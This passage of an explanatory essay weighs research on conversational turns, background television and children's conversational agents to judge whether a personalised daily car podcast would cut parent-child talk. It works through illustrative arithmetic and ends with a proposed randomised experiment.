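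Brushe, Mittinty and colleagues (2025), in *The Causal Effect of Parent–Child Interactions on Child Language Development*, tried to estimate a causal effect without a trial. They followed 296 Australian children from six months to four years and weighted the data so that families with many conversational turns and families with few were similar in education, income, mental health and other respects. They then estimated the whole group's average language score at age four under different amounts of talk. The average would have been about 97 if every child had had as few turns at each age as the child at the 5th percentile, 102 with the median number and 111 with the number at the 95th percentile.

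The researchers call these effects small, even though the differences in talk behind them are very large. At age four, the child at the 5th percentile had 126 turns a day and the median child had 704. More than half of the families had some missing data, which the researchers filled in statistically, and they acknowledge that unmeasured differences could have biased the result. Together, the studies make it likely that back-and-forth talk helps young children's language somewhat, but they give no reason to think that a few turns more or fewer each morning would matter much.

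### Television and talk at home

Television is the best-known case of displacement, in which one activity takes up the time for another. In *Screen Time and Parent-Child Talk* (2024), Brushe, Haag and colleagues used recordings from 220 families in the same Australian project. Each child wore a recorder for one 16-hour day every six months. When the software detected electronic noise, researchers listened and worked out whether it came from a screen, music or something like a microwave.

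By the age of three, the children were exposed to nearly three hours of screen time a day. Each additional minute was associated with 1.1 fewer conversational turns, 6.6 fewer adult words and 4.9 fewer sounds or words from the child. The researchers calculated that, if the relationship is linear, an average three-year-old could be missing 194 conversational turns a day.

That figure probably overstates how much talk the screen displaces. The three-year-olds had about 734 turns in a 16-hour recording, or 0.8 a minute. Even if a child slept for four of those hours, the rate would be only about one a minute, so a minute of television can hardly remove 1.1 turns. Families who watch a lot probably also talk less during the rest of the day, for reasons that have little to do with the screen, though they might instead watch at the times when they would otherwise talk most. The link between screen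 time and turns at age three also appeared only after the researchers adjusted for differences such as the mother's education and psychological distress. In the unadjusted figures, children with more screen time had about as many turns as the others.

An older study, *Audible television and decreased adult words, infant vocalizations, and conversational turns* (2009), avoids some of this problem. Christakis, Gilkerson and colleagues had 329 children under four wear recorders on random days for up to two years, then compared each child's days of heavy television with the same child's days of light television. A lasting difference between talkative and quiet families therefore can't explain the result. According to Brushe and colleagues' summary, adults spoke 770 fewer words for each extra hour of audible television, and conversational turns also fell. Days still differ for other reasons; for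 example, a parent with a cold may talk less and also switch on the television.

Laboratory experiments avoid that objection because the researcher decides when the television is on. Parents play with their toddlers in a room full of toys, with and without a programme in the background. In one experiment, parents spent about 20 per cent less time talking to their children while the television was on, according to ABC News' *Less TV Brings More Parent-Child Interaction*. They were also less attentive and slower to join in the play. For *The Effects Of Background Television* (2014), Tiffany Pempek, Heather Kirkorian and Daniel Anderson later counted the words that parents spoke to 49 toddlers aged one to three, and found fewer words a minute with the television on. The headline of Hollins University's *Professor’s Study Suggests Background TV Harms Toddlers’ Language Development* (2014) overstates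 the result, because the researchers measured the parents' speech and not the toddlers' language development.

The pattern seems to hold outside the laboratory. Keşşafoğlu, Yıldız and colleagues (2025), in *Infants’ background television exposure and maternal language input*, filmed 32 mothers and babies at home in Türkiye for about an hour at 8, 10 and 18 months. At every age, mothers with a television on in the background used fewer words, used a smaller variety of words and asked fewer questions. The drop in questions is especially relevant to a car, where a question from the driver often gets a child talking. But the television tended to stay on or off for the whole visit, so the researchers could not compare the same mother with it on and with it off. They acknowledge that mothers who talk less may be more inclined to leave it on.

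The experiments are the strongest part of this evidence, and they support the critics on one narrow point, that people probably talk less while a programme is playing. They didn't test whether people make up for it by talking more afterwards.

### Why a car may be different

In the television studies, the screen could draw a parent's gaze away from a baby who depended on that gaze. A podcast has no picture, and Nora's father is watching the road whether or not it is playing. Brushe and colleagues separated music from screens and analysed only the screens, so their figures don't show whether audio reduces talk.

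Age should matter too. A one-year-old relies on the adult to start most exchanges and can't comment on a programme. Ben and Nora are old enough for him to say that sharks don't have bones and for her to argue with him. If their father falls silent during the recording, they can interrupt him, as the children in the Jerusalem driving study did.

The podcast is also far shorter than the nearly three hours of screen audio that three-year-olds in the Australian project heard each day, and it leaves most of the drive free for talking.

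Other differences are less favourable. Researchers distinguish background television, which is on while a child does something else, from foreground television, which the child is watching. A programme that mentions Nora by name is meant for the foreground, so she may listen to it much more closely than to the radio and talk less while it lasts. Her father may also shush the children so that everyone can hear, which he would be unlikely to do for a traffic report. Talking over a recording is also harder in a noisy car than in a quiet living room.

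So the television studies can't show how much a recording would change talk in the car. A reasonable guess is that talk would fall during the episode, perhaps by more than the 20 per cent drop in parents' talk in the laboratory, and that it could rise or fall during the rest of the drive.

### Recordings that ask questions

The defence of the podcast depends on parents and children talking more afterwards, and research on reading aloud suggests how it might lead them to. In dialogic reading, an adult stops during a story to ask the child questions or leave sentences for the child to finish, so that the child gradually takes over the storytelling. Ying Xu and colleagues tested whether a conversational agent, a program that talks and listens, could do the adult's part. *Question Generation for Assessing Early Literacy Reading Comprehension* (2025) summarises their result: children with the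 agent said more about the story and less about other things, and they understood the story better.

This is good evidence that a machine's questions can get children to speak, but poor evidence for Altman's podcast, because a recording can't respond to what a child says. When the agent asks why the fox ran away, it waits for the child's answer and replies to it. A podcast that asked Ben how many teeth a shark has would move on whatever he said, as Fortes's quizzes do, leaving his father as the only person in the car who could respond.

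A podcast's inability to hold a conversation could be an advantage. Xu's agent increased what children said, but a child who is talking to a machine isn't talking to a parent. If the podcast could converse, Nora and Ben might talk to it all the way to school while their father said nothing. That would raise a count of the children's speech without giving them the conversation with a parent that Hirsch cared about. The parent in TechRadar's story likewise left ChatGPT to talk about Thomas the Tank Engine in their place. A one-way recording can fill the silence, but it can't reply, so the children still need somebody to talk to about it.

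Researchers have tried several ways of involving the parent. *"Rosita Reads With My Family"* (2023) describes a bilingual agent that Xu's group built for parents and children to use when reading together. StoryBuddy lets parents choose how much to take part. *ContextQ* (2024), the question generator that privacyux mentions, was also designed for parents and children reading together. On the school run, an agent could end the episode with a question for the father to ask Nora.

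Writing such questions is no longer a major obstacle. *Question Generation for Assessing Early Literacy Reading Comprehension* presents a method that produces them from any text and adjusts the difficulty for children from kindergarten to second grade, which would suit Ben better than Nora. The method outperformed earlier ones on a collection of fairy tales with ready-made questions. But a comprehension question has a correct answer, which children can give in one word. "What time is your game?" tests whether Nora was listening, while "Are you still playing in goal?" might start a conversation, but an agent with access only to the calendar would have no basis for asking the second question.

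Unlike an ordinary story, the podcast is also about the children who hear it. Natalia Kucirkova, who studies personalised children's books, and two co-authors reported in 2014 that preschoolers learned more new words from the parts of a picture book that were about them than from the other parts. Only 18 children took part, and an adult read them the book. The result suggests that children pay closer attention to material about themselves, which helps the podcast as entertainment. It doesn't show whether they also talk more, since a child who is paying close attention may be quiet. *Characterizing LLM-Empowered Personalized Story-Reading and Interaction for Children* (2025), an early study of stories personalised by a language model, draws on the perspectives of several groups with a stake in such tools. Those perspectives can help designers, but measuring how much families talk would require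 recordings of them.

Listening to a podcast together is similar to watching television together. *Daily television exposure, parent conversation during shared television viewing and socioeconomic status* examines whether children whose families talk with them about programmes are more curious when they reach kindergarten. Parents reported how often somebody in the family talked with the child about what they were watching, from never to often. The researchers had no measure of how much most of these families talked away from the screen, so they couldn't separate families who talk about television from families who talk about everything. A survey of podcast users would have the same problem, because parents who reported lively conversations in the car might have had them before they started using a generated podcast.

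Brushe and colleagues don't expect families to give up screens, and they suggest that parents talk with children about what they watch. In the car, the father could similarly pause the episode to ask a question, though he may have put the podcast on to get some peace.

### The arithmetic of one drive

Whether a daily recording would reduce talk between parents and children depends on how much a family talks during the recording, how much they talk afterwards, and how much they would have talked without it. An example with invented figures shows how these combine.

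A family has a 15-minute drive and normally talks at 2 turns a minute, which makes 30 turns. One morning the parent plays a 6-minute podcast. Talk drops to 0.5 turns a minute while it is on, so those 6 minutes contain 3 turns. To end up with as many turns as usual, the family has to fit the other 27 into the remaining 9 minutes:

rate needed = (usual turns − turns during the recording) ÷ minutes left

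This gives (30 − 3) ÷ 9, or 3 turns a minute. If the family goes back to its usual 2 a minute, it has 3 + 18 = 21 turns, 9 fewer than it would have had without the podcast.

Romeo and colleagues found that children averaged three conversational turns a minute in the busiest hour of their weekend. The podcast would therefore have to start a conversation about that lively every school day. That is a lot to expect from a mention of a soccer fixture, but it is possible for nine minutes, since one child in the study kept up more than five turns a minute for a whole hour.

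But the usual rate of 2 turns a minute may be too high. Children in Romeo et al.'s trial averaged about 50 turns an hour over the whole day, or 0.8 a minute. A quiet family that talks at that rate in the car has 12 turns on a normal drive. It needs only 1 turn a minute after the podcast to match that, and one good topic might be enough.

Now suppose that a family usually has the radio on for the whole drive and talks over it at 1 turn a minute, for a total of 15. If the parent plays the same podcast instead and then leaves the radio off, the family needs (15 − 3) ÷ 9, or about 1.3 turns a minute, after the episode to match its usual total. At 2 turns a minute, it reaches 21, which is 6 more than with the radio. If the parent turns the radio back on after the episode, the family has 3 + 9 = 12 turns, 3 fewer than usual.

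The table adds a family that normally listens to an audiobook and shows how much a 3-minute episode helps. The quiet family's rate follows the trial's average, and the other rates are invented.

| What the family normally does | Usual turns in 15 minutes | Turns a minute needed after a 6-minute podcast | After a 3-minute podcast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks, at 2 turns a minute | 30 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Talks a little, at 0.8 a minute | 12 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
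| Plays the radio, at 1 a minute | 15 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Plays an audiobook, at 0.5 a minute | 7.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Whether a daily recording would reduce talk depends mostly on what it replaces. Hirsch seems to have had the talkative family in mind, and that family would probably lose more than it gained from the podcast. The audiobook family would lose nothing unless the podcast somehow made it quieter than the audiobook did. For the family with the radio, the parent's decision to leave the radio off afterwards matters more than the podcast, and the parent could do that without making one.

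The result also depends heavily on the assumption of 0.5 turns a minute during the episode. If talk fell by only 20 per cent, as in the laboratory experiment, the talkative family would still have 1.6 turns a minute while listening. It would then need just under 2.3 a minute afterwards, only slightly more than usual. The experiment measured time spent talking, not turns, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the example may overstate how much the podcast would reduce talk.

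Even a loss of 9 turns would be small compared with a child's whole day. The median four-year-old in Brushe and colleagues' study of language development had 704 turns a day, so 9 is about 1 per cent. Children with 704 turns a day scored about 5 points higher on the language test than those with 126. If each turn counted equally, 9 turns would correspond to less than a tenth of a point. The study measured days at home with a younger child, and a father who leaves for work after the school run may have far fewer turns with his child. Still, these figures don't support a claim that the podcast would damage a child's language.

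Most critics cared about closeness, which a count of conversational turns measures badly. A child asking "Can you turn it up?" and a parent answering "Yes" counts as one turn, and so does a girl telling her father that her best friend isn't speaking to her and him asking why. A podcast could replace the second kind of exchange with the first without changing the total.

### An experiment that would settle it

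Researchers could test the podcast fairly cheaply. They would recruit families with children aged about five to ten and a drive to school of at least ten minutes, and first record a normal week of drives to learn how much each family talks and what it usually plays. They would then randomly assign each family to hear a generated podcast about themselves, an ordinary children's podcast of the same length, or no audio. Random assignment would keep talkative families from all choosing the same option, a problem that weakens most of the research on television at home.

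The group that hears ordinary audio is essential. If families talked less with the generated podcast than in silence, but no less than with an ordinary podcast, the finding would be an equally strong objection to children's radio and audiobooks. If they talked more with the generated podcast than with the ordinary one, its defenders would have their first real evidence that hearing about one's own day starts conversations.

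Researchers would need to count conversational turns over the entire drive, because a count that stopped when the episode ended would almost certainly favour the critics. They should also record the family at dinner a few times. A father who heard about the game in the morning may ask about it in the evening, and a child who already talked about it in the car may have less to say.

How many families this takes depends on how much they differ. In Romeo et al.'s trial, the typical spread between families was about 40 per cent of the average number of turns, which would be 12 turns on a drive with 30. Suppose the researchers want to detect a difference of 6 turns between two groups. A common rule of thumb, which gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of that size, is:

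families per group = 16 × (spread ÷ difference)²

This gives 16 × (12 ÷ 6)², or 64 families in each group and 192 in all. Averaging each family's turns over several weeks of drives would reduce the effect of unusual mornings, so fewer families might be enough.

People would have to check the counts from LENA's software, which agreed with human listeners on only 71 per cent of electronic noise, according to Brushe and colleagues. The software could easily mistake a lifelike generated voice in a car for an adult's. If Ben answered the podcast and the software labelled its voice as his father's, it would record a conversation that never happened. Human listeners could also note who started each exchange and whether it went beyond requests to change the volume.

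The experiment should last a whole school term, since a family may talk excitedly about its first episode and ignore the thirtieth. Within the podcast group, the researchers could also have the agent end the episode with a question for the parent to ask on randomly chosen mornings. They could then compare how much each family talks on days with and without the question, to learn whether one extra sentence in the script is enough to get people talking.
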